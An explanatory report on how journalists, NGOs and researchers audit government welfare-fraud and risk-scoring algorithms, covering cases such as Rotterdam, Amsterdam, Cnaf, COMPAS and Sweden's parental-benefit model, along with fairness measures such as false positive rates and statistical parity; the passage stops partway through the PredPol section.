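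Requesters gradually learned the names of five models, some of their data sources and which organisations exchanged data with the DWP. The department then released a fairness analysis of the Advances model to one requester. The analysis contained results from testing the finished model, whereas an impact assessment describes risks before a system goes into use.

The Guardian's December 2024 article *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* reported on the analysis. The department had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not tested for bias by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. Months earlier, it had publicly given assurances that the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination. It defended the system by pointing out that a human makes the final decision on each payment.

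The finding carries weight because it comes from the agency itself, which had data that no outsider had, but it answers only the questions the agency chose to ask. The release covered only one of the five and did not give outsiders the model. But it followed five years during which the department treated far less specific information as too dangerous to publish.

### France's family benefits fund

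France's family benefits fund, Cnaf, calculates more than 13 million risk scores each month from data on more than 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital rights group. In 2023 the group obtained and published the code for versions of the scoring system that the fund had used until 2018, but the fund refused to release the version it was then using.

La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations demanded that the fund abandon the algorithm. The director did not answer, and under French law his silence counted as a refusal from 16 September 2024. A month later the organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul that refusal (case 498440). Ten more groups, including trade unions and AlgorithmWatch, had joined by January 2026, bringing the total to 25.

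On 15 January 2026 the fund published the source code of a new model that it had started using that month. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to the court, describes the calculation this made public. The fund uses two years of a household's data to calculate two scores, one for the months in which the fund obtained incomes through a newer monthly reporting system and one for the remaining months. It then combines them into a weighted final score.

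The published programs include each variable's coefficient, the number that determines how much the variable raises or lowers the score. The exponential of a coefficient is called an odds ratio, and the variable multiplies the odds of the predicted outcome by that amount. A coefficient of 0.5, for example, gives an odds ratio of about 1.65, which would raise a household's risk from 10% to about 15.5%. Anyone can therefore identify the variables that count against a household, because their odds ratios are above 1.

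Five days after publishing this code, the fund filed a court brief. According to the plaintiffs, the fund still defended the secrecy of the current algorithm's source code in that brief and did not mention the publication. Its lawyers may have been thinking of the previous model, which was in use when the case began. La Quadrature du Net requested that older model on 28 January and had received no reply when it wrote its own brief. The plaintiffs therefore still lacked the details of the model they had sued over, because the published code was for a model that did not exist in that form when they sued.

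The most useful document in the case may be a study by the fund's own statisticians. They compared the households with the top 5% of scores with all households on the fund's books in 2024, under both the old and the new model. The highest-scoring group contained a disproportionate share of people receiving minimum income, housing support or benefits for disabled children, among others. The plaintiffs could get the study because some of them sit on the fund's AI ethics committee, which had received a copy.

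The fund told the court that its study was not reliable or significant evidence of discrimination. One difficulty with the study is that score-based checks reach far fewer than 5% of households. In 2021 the fund made 254,158 such checks among 13.66 million households, or about 1.9%. The plaintiffs answer that inspectors work from lists sorted by score, so nearly everyone they check is in the top 5%. They also cite the ethics committee's minutes, according to which inspectors check almost all households in the top 1%. The groups in the study are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the people investigated too, though the study did not measure that.

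Overrepresentation also does not show how often the model wrongly flags people in these groups. The fund acknowledges that its targeting affects low-income households more than richer ones "by construction", but argues that it needs the variables to calculate benefits anyway. The plaintiffs reply that using a fact to calculate a payment is different from using it to choose whom to investigate. They needed to know the variables and the direction of their effects to make this argument, and the published code provides both for the new model.

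La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. If it finds the original refusal lawful, the plaintiffs want it to rule on the new model as well.

### Spain's BOSCO ruling

In Spain, a dispute over source code reached a final judgment. It concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. The energy ministry developed it, and electricity companies use it to process applications. BOSCO applies conditions from the regulations and does not learn from past cases, so any error in it comes from how programmers translated the law into code.

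Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018, but the ministry did not provide it. In 2019 the national transparency council ordered the release of the technical specification and test results, but accepted that intellectual property protected the source code. From its work on the program, Civio concluded that BOSCO was rejecting some people entitled to the discount, including some who received a widow's pension.

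Civio sued for the code and lost twice. The lower courts accepted the intellectual property argument and also feared that attackers could use the code to find security weaknesses. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those decisions and ordered the state to give Civio access. It ruled that intellectual property is not an absolute barrier and that judges must weigh it against the public's right to know how the state makes decisions. On security, it reasoned that outside scrutiny can also help improve a program, and that possible weaknesses did not justify keeping all the code secret.

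The judgment strongly supports requesters when a program decides who is entitled to a benefit, especially if the state owns the code. Knowing the legal conditions for the electricity discount only helps people apply correctly, so the argument that disclosure would let them game the system hardly applies. It is less clear how much the judgment helps with a fraud model, because an agency with a secret risk score could still invoke the separate exemptions in Spanish transparency law for inspections and for preventing offences. The case also took seven years, which is a long delay when the program runs every day.

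### Immigration records in the United States

Immigration agencies can refuse a request on several grounds at once. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets them withhold trade secrets, private personal information and, under exemption 7(E), law-enforcement techniques whose disclosure could help people circumvent the law. Democracy Forward obtained records about the monitoring contract at the immigration agency ICE, but the redacted records revealed little about where the data came from.

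Federal agencies normally have 20 working days to respond, and if they miss the deadline, the requester can go directly to court. The agency then usually has to list the documents it is withholding and justify each exemption. The list can reveal records the requester did not know about. But lawsuits take money and lawyers, and a judge may defer to the agency's description of the danger of disclosure.

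Requests for data on a program's results can succeed where an agency would use exemption 7(E) to withhold its methods. ICE uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain or release people it arrests. The New York Civil Liberties Union used FOI law to obtain data on how many people in the New York area ICE had released after rating them as low risk. ICE released about 47% of them from 2013 to June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. It had changed the program in 2017 so that the program no longer recommended release. The organisation used these figures in a class action in 2020, without needing the program's code.

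## What can be learned by running a model the government has handed over?

An auditor who has a copy of a model can change one fact about a person and see how the score changes. Few outsiders have been able to do this with a government system. The fullest example is the audit of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, which showed what raised people's scores but not how often the model was wrong about each group.

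### How the reporters got Rotterdam's files

In response to its first request, Lighthouse Reports received the source code, the list of variables with their relative importance, the city's performance evaluations and the handbook for its data scientists. Lighthouse's *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes how this material allowed a partial audit of matters such as data quality and accuracy. The newsroom could not score anyone until the city released the model file in autumn 2022, after months of negotiation and, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the prospect of a court case.

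Rotterdam refused to release the training data because of privacy. Instead it sent a web page of histograms, one for each variable. A histogram can show how long people had lived at their address, but not whether the recent arrivals were mostly women or mostly people who spoke Dutch poorly. The reporters found the individual records behind the charts in the page's source code. The records covered 12,707 people the city had investigated and did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes.

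The city confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident and asked the reporters to delete them. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters decided to keep them for their analysis and delete them after publication. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers points out that even with this luck, the public got a full picture only six years after the city deployed the model.

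### How the model produced a score

The model used 315 inputs to give each of about 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score between 0 and 1. It consisted of 500 decision trees, trained in sequence so that each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree asked up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person was a woman, and assigned a number based on the answers. The model added up the person's 500 numbers and converted the total into the risk score. Rotterdam treated the top 10% of scores as high risk and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year.

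With the French family benefits fund's model, anyone can read the effect of a variable from its coefficient. This isn't possible with Rotterdam's decision trees because the effect of one variable depends on the others. A tree may use data about children to score women and data about finances to score men, so being a woman can raise one person's score and lower another's. To find out how gender affects scores overall, an auditor has to run the model on many people's data.

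The files also revealed crude design choices. Caseworkers' subjective judgements made up 54 of the inputs. For certain fields, the model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so a note that someone "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a note that they did not.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If this means it found 50% more violations, 100 checks would find about 32 among people the model chose, compared with about 21 among people chosen at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the performance curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right, but most of the people flagged would still have done nothing wrong.

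### Comparing the real groups

The reporters first scored the real records and compared the selection rates of different groups. The model treats two groups equally in this test if

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means that the model rates a person as high risk, and G records whether the person belongs to the group. Researchers call this condition statistical parity. It means that a parent should be as likely to get a high-risk rating as someone without children.

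The model failed this test for several groups. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the rate expected from their share of the data. People who had not passed the city's Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in that group as those who had.

This comparison shows that parents scored higher than other recipients, but not why. The two groups also differ in age, relationships and housing, and any of these differences could have raised the parents' scores.

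### Changing one trait for everyone

To separate these causes, the reporters made two copies of the whole dataset. They set everyone's gender to male in one copy and to female in the other, left all other inputs alone, and scored both. This tests controlled statistical parity:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

C stands for the person's other characteristics, which are the same on both sides. The model always gives identical inputs the same score, so the condition holds for a person only if changing the trait does not move them across the high-risk threshold. The reporters counted the high-risk people in each copy and compared the totals.

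Copies in which everyone was a woman produced 1.25 times as many high-risk ratings as copies in which everyone was a man. The average score rose by almost 0.02, about twice the difference between the real women and men. The women in the data evidently had other characteristics that lowered their scores and hid part of the effect of gender. But when the reporters gave everyone one child, the overrepresentation was only 1.09, so most of the gap between real parents and other recipients came from other characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood.

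Language had a larger effect. About 20 inputs measured how well people spoke Dutch or how they were progressing with the language requirement. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when all of these inputs were set to poor Dutch as when all were set to good Dutch.

Many inputs cannot sensibly change alone. For example, someone recorded as a parent must have at least one child. The reporters found more than 130 such rules in the code and data, and they changed linked inputs together where necessary.

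The copied-dataset test detects only the effect of the inputs the auditor changes. Rotterdam's model had no input for ethnicity, so the reporters used language as the closest proxy. A model without a gender input would automatically pass a copied-dataset test for gender, even if it flagged far more women because of their work histories. An auditor therefore also needs to compare the model's results for real groups.

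### Building whole profiles

The reporters also changed several traits at once to create profiles based on people they had interviewed. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list of 30,000 ordered from lowest to highest risk. Changing the profile's sex to female moved it 4,542 places closer to an investigation. Having two children added 2,134 places, being single after a long relationship added 3,267, and having trouble paying bills added 1,959. The resulting single mother ranked 28,717th, well inside the riskiest 10%.

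These ranks are only estimates, because the reporters did not have the scores of all 30,000 recipients. Instead, they generated a random set of scores with the average and spread that the city had given them.

The largest difference was between the profiles of a migrant mother and a single Dutch man. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the migrant mother's traits, the model classified more than 26% as high risk, over five times as many as with the single Dutch man's traits. The reporters had chosen traits they already knew would raise scores, so this difference is an extreme, not the typical gap between migrants and other residents.

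Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the list of variables was enough to identify the bias before the city used the model. They analysed the indicators in a public letter from a city official and traced the emphasis on motherhood and migration to older Dutch welfare policy. The list could certainly have led reporters to ask about language and family, but they could not have predicted the size or direction of every effect without running the model. Turkish speakers, for example, turned out to be underrepresented among high-risk people.

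### What the Rotterdam audit could not establish

The reporters never received the labels recording which people had broken the rules. Without the labels, they could not calculate a false positive rate or precision for any group, or tell whether parents, for example, broke the rules more often than other recipients. Even with them, the reporters could not have fully answered that last question, because the city finds more violations among people it checks more often, and its label for fraud included honest mistakes.

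The records were also unrepresentative. About 50% of the people in the training data had committed some violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Scores in the training data were therefore higher than in the city as a whole, so the threshold the reporters derived from them was too high. With an estimate of the real threshold, the share of migrant-mother copies rated high risk rose from 26% to nearly 50%. The direction of the differences is more reliable than these percentages, and the reporters got similar results with other thresholds.

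The training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880. Yet youth raised scores more than any other trait, so the model's strongest pattern was based partly on very few cases.

Changing a trait for everyone also creates some people who are unlikely to exist, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The model may have learned little about such combinations, and its scores for them are weak evidence about real recipients. Finally, the audit covered the version used in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, although about 70% of the variables were the same as in the 2017–2018 version.

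The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some people born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. The city's code contained a script to check whether certain groups were overrepresented. Staff had never run it, though they had done similar checks. Outsiders can now repeat some of this work on the website *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, which lets visitors explore the model.

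### Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests for them

Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its Smart Check model almost at once. The city was developing it to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. The model used 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. The reporters could inspect the model and its code, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. They therefore designed tests for the city to run on the real data, and the city gave them counts of right and wrong predictions for eight demographic groupings.

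This gave them what Rotterdam had withheld. The results for the first version of the model show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model looks slightly harsher on Dutch applicants when judged by precision, but the other three measures show it was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. These measures generally cannot all be equal across both groups when one group's applications contain more problems. Amsterdam chose to equalise the last of these measures to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

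The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

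To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city ended the pilot that November.

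Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The threshold was probably too low for live applications, which would explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged. Chance may have contributed, since so few applications were divided between the groups. A good result on old data did not guarantee a good result in use, and the outside auditors could see that only because they received data from both stages.

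The reporters also found that full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality widened the gap. The Algorithm Register's entry for *Researchworthiness* lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide, but the city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

This arrangement requires trust, because a city that runs the tests could return false numbers. The reporters saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched internal reports. However, the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some figures differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain.

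### DUO had no data on students' origins

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 the student-grant agency, DUO, used a simple risk score to help decide whose address to check. The score depended on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. A copied-dataset test could not have revealed ethnic bias because ethnicity was not an input, and DUO did not record students' origins either.

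In June 2023 journalists reported that more than 95% of the students appealing against decisions by DUO, the Dutch education agency, had a migration background. DUO then commissioned a study from the NGO Algorithm Audit, whose *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* describes how the data was assembled. DUO sent students' citizen numbers, risk categories and the results of any checks to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The office linked these to records of where the students and their parents were born and released only totals, covering more than 300,000 students.

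The totals showed bias at two stages. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that the algorithm rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. Staff then chose whom to visit, and they selected students with a migration background 6.2 times as often as other students. Even among students with low risk scores, staff selected those with a migration background 1.8 times as often. An auditor with only the algorithm would have missed that the staff's choices made the disparity much larger.

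The same students also accounted for more of the grants that DUO judged improper. Algorithm Audit attributes this mainly to the extra checks, so a group's record of violations is weak evidence that it deserves more suspicion.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) then asked whether an auditor could have spotted the problem without any data on origins. Their software starts with all students in one group. It repeatedly splits the group in which the high-risk ratings vary most, until further splits would make the groups too small. They set aside a fifth of the data to check whether the differences between groups were due to chance.

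The software sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups, in which the algorithm had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students as high risk. Students in the highest-risk group were more often vocational students and lived closer to their parents. Using the official totals, the researchers estimated that 41% of this group had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% of the middle group and 10% of the lowest-risk group.

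The differences in risk ratings are unsurprising, since the software grouped students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores. The important finding is the link to migration background, and establishing it still required the statistics office's data. Without such data, an auditor can use the method to identify which groups to look at but not to establish discrimination, as Holstege and colleagues acknowledge.

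### In Telangana, neither the state nor the vendor gave access

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check whether people qualify for welfare. The system links records from pension, housing, vehicle and other databases, which often spell the same person's name or address differently. Its matching software groups similar records, compares pairs and estimates how likely each pair is to describe the same person. Pairs that score above a threshold count as matches. If the software wrongly matches a poor family with a car owner, the family can lose its food rations.

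Al Jazeera reported in January 2024 that people had lost benefits through such errors. Amnesty International spent a year trying to measure how common the errors were. The authority had refused to release the source code under India's right-to-information law, saying that the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it. It did not consider whether the public interest outweighed those rights, although the law allows disclosure on that ground.

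Amnesty therefore planned to test EntityMatch, the general product on which the state's system is built. Posidex sold access to it. The researchers would submit invented records with a known number of true matches, vary the details, and count how many true matches the software missed and how many false ones it made. They could also see whether it made more errors for some groups. Earlier information requests by other researchers had revealed how the state's data was structured, so the invented records could resemble the real ones.

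The test never took place because access cost too much. Amnesty also warns that buyers of such software may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which could prevent them from publishing what they find. Posidex had not replied to a letter about Amnesty's findings by the time of publication.

Even a completed test would have measured a system somewhat different from Telangana's. The state could have chosen a different threshold or compared different fields, and either choice would change the number of false matches. Amnesty could describe how the software probably worked and why errors were likely, but could not say how many families it had wrongly excluded.

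### How protected data can hide disparities

Agencies that share data usually try to protect the people in it, for example by releasing totals, a small sample or synthetic records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how this affects an audit. They trained models on two American datasets, one on people released from prison in Georgia and one on health insurance in New York. They measured racial disparities with complete data, then repeated the audit with lower-quality data and compared the results.

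Audits using synthetic data performed worst. They underestimated every real disparity, and with one of the four methods for generating the data, treatment looked equal whether or not it was. Small samples could also indicate bias against the wrong group. In one case with a modest disparity, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. Removing an important input before querying the model tended to hide large disparities.

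Rotterdam allows a partial comparison, because the reporters repeated their tests on synthetic records they generated themselves. Most results were similar, though the penalty for poor Dutch was larger. But in the comparison of real groups, the slight disadvantage for women became a slight disadvantage for men. The copied-dataset test may be more reliable on synthetic data because the auditor sets the trait directly, so it matters less whether the data preserves the links between that trait and the other variables.

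Totals were more reliable. Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to the counts of right and wrong predictions, a technique called differential privacy that makes it harder to learn anything about any one person. Audits of more than 5,000 people stayed accurate even with strong privacy protection, while smaller audits needed less noise to stay accurate.

However, totals can only show disparities between the groups someone chose to count. Suppose a model scores 100 people in each of four groups and flags 10 Dutch men, 20 Dutch women, 20 migrant men and 10 migrant women. The selection rate is 15% for men, women, Dutch people and migrants, yet the model flags Dutch women and migrant men twice as often as the other two groups. Amsterdam's counts covered one trait at a time, so they could not have revealed a pattern like this.

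### The case for secure data rooms

A secure data room would let auditors work with complete records on a protected computer system, either by logging in or by sending it their code. They could take away only totals that had been checked. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour et al., 2025) recommends this approach for detailed audits, alongside basic statistics that every agency would have to publish.

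They argue that European data protection law does not prevent such access. The law limits data to what is necessary for a purpose, but also requires the data to be adequate for that purpose. Financial auditors already get access to confidential records, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. Welfare agencies have no comparable duty under that act.

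The DUO study shows that part of this is already feasible, since the statistics office linked very sensitive records in a protected environment and released rounded totals. It also suggests that an independent host should run the data room, because it could assure outsiders that nobody had altered the numbers. In Amsterdam, the agency under examination produced the numbers itself. Even with an independent host, auditors would still need to verify that the agency had supplied the model it actually used and all the relevant records.

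With this kind of access, the Rotterdam reporters could have calculated false positive rates for each group and would not have had to rely on a badly made web page. But the city chose to withhold the results of its investigations, and a data room would not have changed that decision. A data room would not have helped in Telangana either, unless the law had required the state or Posidex to put the matching software in it.

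## What can be learned from outcomes when the model stays secret?

An auditor who never sees a model can still find out which people it selected and what happened to them. Outcome data of the kind Rotterdam withheld can be used to estimate how often a system is wrong about each group, but usually not to identify what in the model causes the errors.

### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

In the best-known audit of this kind, the newsroom ProPublica tested COMPAS in 2016 without access to its formula. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, gives defendants in American courts a score from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to commit another crime. ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, where courts used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial and where strong open-records laws applied.

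For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They then searched about 80,000 criminal records from the court clerk's website for later offences, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% contained an error.

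ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. It treated as a flag every score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk. The error rates come from 7,214 people with two years of records. The table shows the two largest groups.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
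|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate (TPR): share of reoffenders flagged | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that such a score meant about the same thing for both groups, since roughly six in ten people who received one reoffended, whether they were Black or white.

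The gap in false positive rates was wider in relative terms when ProPublica used a threshold of 8 instead of 5, which some critics thought was too low. The rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova calculated that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

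ProPublica also mishandled people scored too recently to have two years of records. It kept those who had already reoffended and dropped the rest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, which lowers the overall share of reoffenders from 45.1% to 36.2%. ProPublica's precision figures are therefore also too high. But the paper reports little change in the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

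### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the measures in this dispute are tied together by simple arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−precision)/precision × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. To see where the formula comes from, take a tool with 60% precision and a 60% TPR, and use it on two groups of 1,000 people.

In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so 500 of the 1,000 people reoffend, and the tool flags 300 of them. Its precision is 60%, so it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of 17%. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 60% of its flags are correct, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be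 flagged in the first group.

In Broward County, the difference in reoffending rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about three fairness conditions. A given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or those rates are nearly equal. The proof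 also applies to human judges if their decisions amount to scores.

So an auditor has to decide which measure matters, and that depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag added 30 days in jail, then at the Broward error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 13.5 extra days there, and white defendants who would not have reoffended would spend 7. This gap would exist even if the tool's precision were equal for both groups. For a tool that offers people help, a low true positive rate may be the bigger problem, because many people who need help would not get it.

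Equalising one measure between groups can also make another worse. Chouldechova estimated that to bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one while keeping precision equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. That increase could be smaller if precision were allowed to differ between the groups.

### Three years of refusals in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate. The benefit compensates parents who miss work to care for a sick child. The agency stopped using the model in 2025, according to a decision by the data protection authority, IMY, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025).

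Lighthouse Reports first requested information about the agency's algorithms in October 2021. Over the next three years, according to its investigation *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, it sent dozens of FOI requests and went to court twice. The agency would not even disclose how many people its models had flagged, arguing that fraudsters could use the information. As a test, the reporters requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports. The agency refused to release those too, saying they were confidential.

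The agency refused to give the reporters the dataset, but they eventually got it from the ISF, an inspectorate that supervises the agency. The ISF had published a report in 2018 concluding that the parental-benefit model did not treat applicants equally, and the reporters used FOI law to request the data behind it. Someone who is refused data can therefore look for a regulator, auditor or statistics office that holds a copy.

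The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, including whether it found a mistake in each person's application. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency chose the other 1,047 at random. The ISF supplied five versions of the dataset, one each for gender, income, education, birth abroad and foreign background. In Swedish statistics, a person has a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad. The reporters could not link the versions, so they could not examine groups such as women with a foreign background. They also had no code and no list of the model's inputs.

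### What the six tests found

Lighthouse Reports and its partner, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, applied six tests. The results of the first three appear below as ratios, so 2 means the first group's rate was twice the second's.

| Measure | Women / men | Foreign / Swedish background | No degree / degree | Income below / above median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | over 1.5 | almost 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
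| False positive rate | over 1.7 | 2.4 | over 3 | over 3 |
| Precision | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.09 |

The rates were low, since the 5,082 people made up only about 0.5% of applicants. But a person with a foreign background who had made no mistake was 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as a similar person with a Swedish background. As in Amsterdam, though, precision was higher for people with a foreign background, meaning that flags on them were more often correct.

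Higher base rates could explain part of that pattern, as in the COMPAS dispute. The fourth test, which Lighthouse calls equal burden, accounts for this by comparing a group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the people the model flagged. People with a foreign background, people without a degree and people on low incomes each made up a larger share of those flagged than of the mistakes.

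The evidence is clearer still for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, so a difference in mistake rates cannot justify the model flagging them more often. Its flags on women were also slightly less reliable. An earlier randomised experiment supports the finding about mistakes. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) estimated that 19% of women's use of the benefit was excessive, compared with 28% of men's.

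For the last two tests, the reporters used the agency's fairness procedure, which they had obtained through an FOI request. The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. The only group that failed was people with higher education, whose share had halved.

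This standard is very loose. Men were 44% of the random sample, so the model would still pass if men made up just over 22% of the people it selected, or about 3.5 women for every man.

If a group fails the first step, the second step compares its share of the selected people with its share of the mistakes found among them. The group passes if the two shares differ by no more than 10 percentage points. If the model selected equally many people from two groups, both could pass even if its precision were 1.5 times as high for one as for the other. Every group in the Swedish data passed this step, so the model needed no adjustment under the agency's procedure.

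### Why the random sample matters

Only the 1,047 randomly selected cases could show whether women made more mistakes than men. The reporters also used this sample to represent all applicants. Men made up 43.94% of it, so the reporters estimated that about 429,600 of the 977,730 applicants in 2017 were men. They then used the share of random cases without a mistake to estimate how many of those men had done nothing wrong. The false positive rate for men was the number the model had wrongly flagged divided by this estimate. Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018) counts about 836,600 recipients that year, but this lower total would not change the ratios between groups.

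In a random check that the agency used to estimate fraud, 20.2% of applications contained a mistake. At that rate, 1,047 cases are enough to measure the difference between men's and women's mistake rates only to within about five percentage points. This uncertainty has little effect on the false positive ratios. Most applicants in every group made no mistake, so an error of a few points in the base rate barely changes the estimated number of applicants without one. The reporters also randomly resampled the data 10,000 times to check that the differences between groups were unlikely to be due to chance.

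For a fair comparison, officials must check the random cases as thoroughly as the flagged ones. A fraud investigator who reads bank records will find mistakes that a caseworker making a phone call will miss. If flagged people get the more thorough check, they will appear to make more mistakes, compared with the random group, than they really do.

### The agency's reply

The agency did not dispute the reporters' analysis, although it had rejected the ISF's similar findings years before. It argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also said its models were more accurate than random selection. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* quotes the agency's earlier assurance that people entitled to a benefit will receive it whether or not the system flags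 them.

An investigation can do harm even if a careful investigator prevents a wrong refusal. Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) describes how people with the highest scores went straight to a department that handles suspected crime. Its investigators could look through their social media, obtain data from banks and schools, and interview their neighbours. Payments could be delayed in the meantime. The final decision does not undo any of this. The agency said its fairness procedure was "appropriate", but never explained why it had designed one if being selected was harmless.

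The audit has other limits. Its data was seven years old when the results came out in 2024, and the agency refused to supply newer figures. The records do not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. Without the model's inputs, nobody outside the agency could tell why it flagged so many women.

### PredPol and the neighbourhoods it targeted

Outcomes are harder to interpret when a system selects places. PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, sold police forces predictions of where crime would happen. Each prediction marked a box of about 500 by 500 feet on a map, for one police shift. The software used the time, place and type of past crime reports, but no data on race.

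A link on the Los Angeles police website led reporters to unprotected online storage containing more than seven million crime predictions. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation with Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million of them, produced for 38 agencies between 2018 and 2021. The reporters excluded predictions from outside the contract periods and any agency with less than six months of data. They then compared the predicted locations with census data on the residents.

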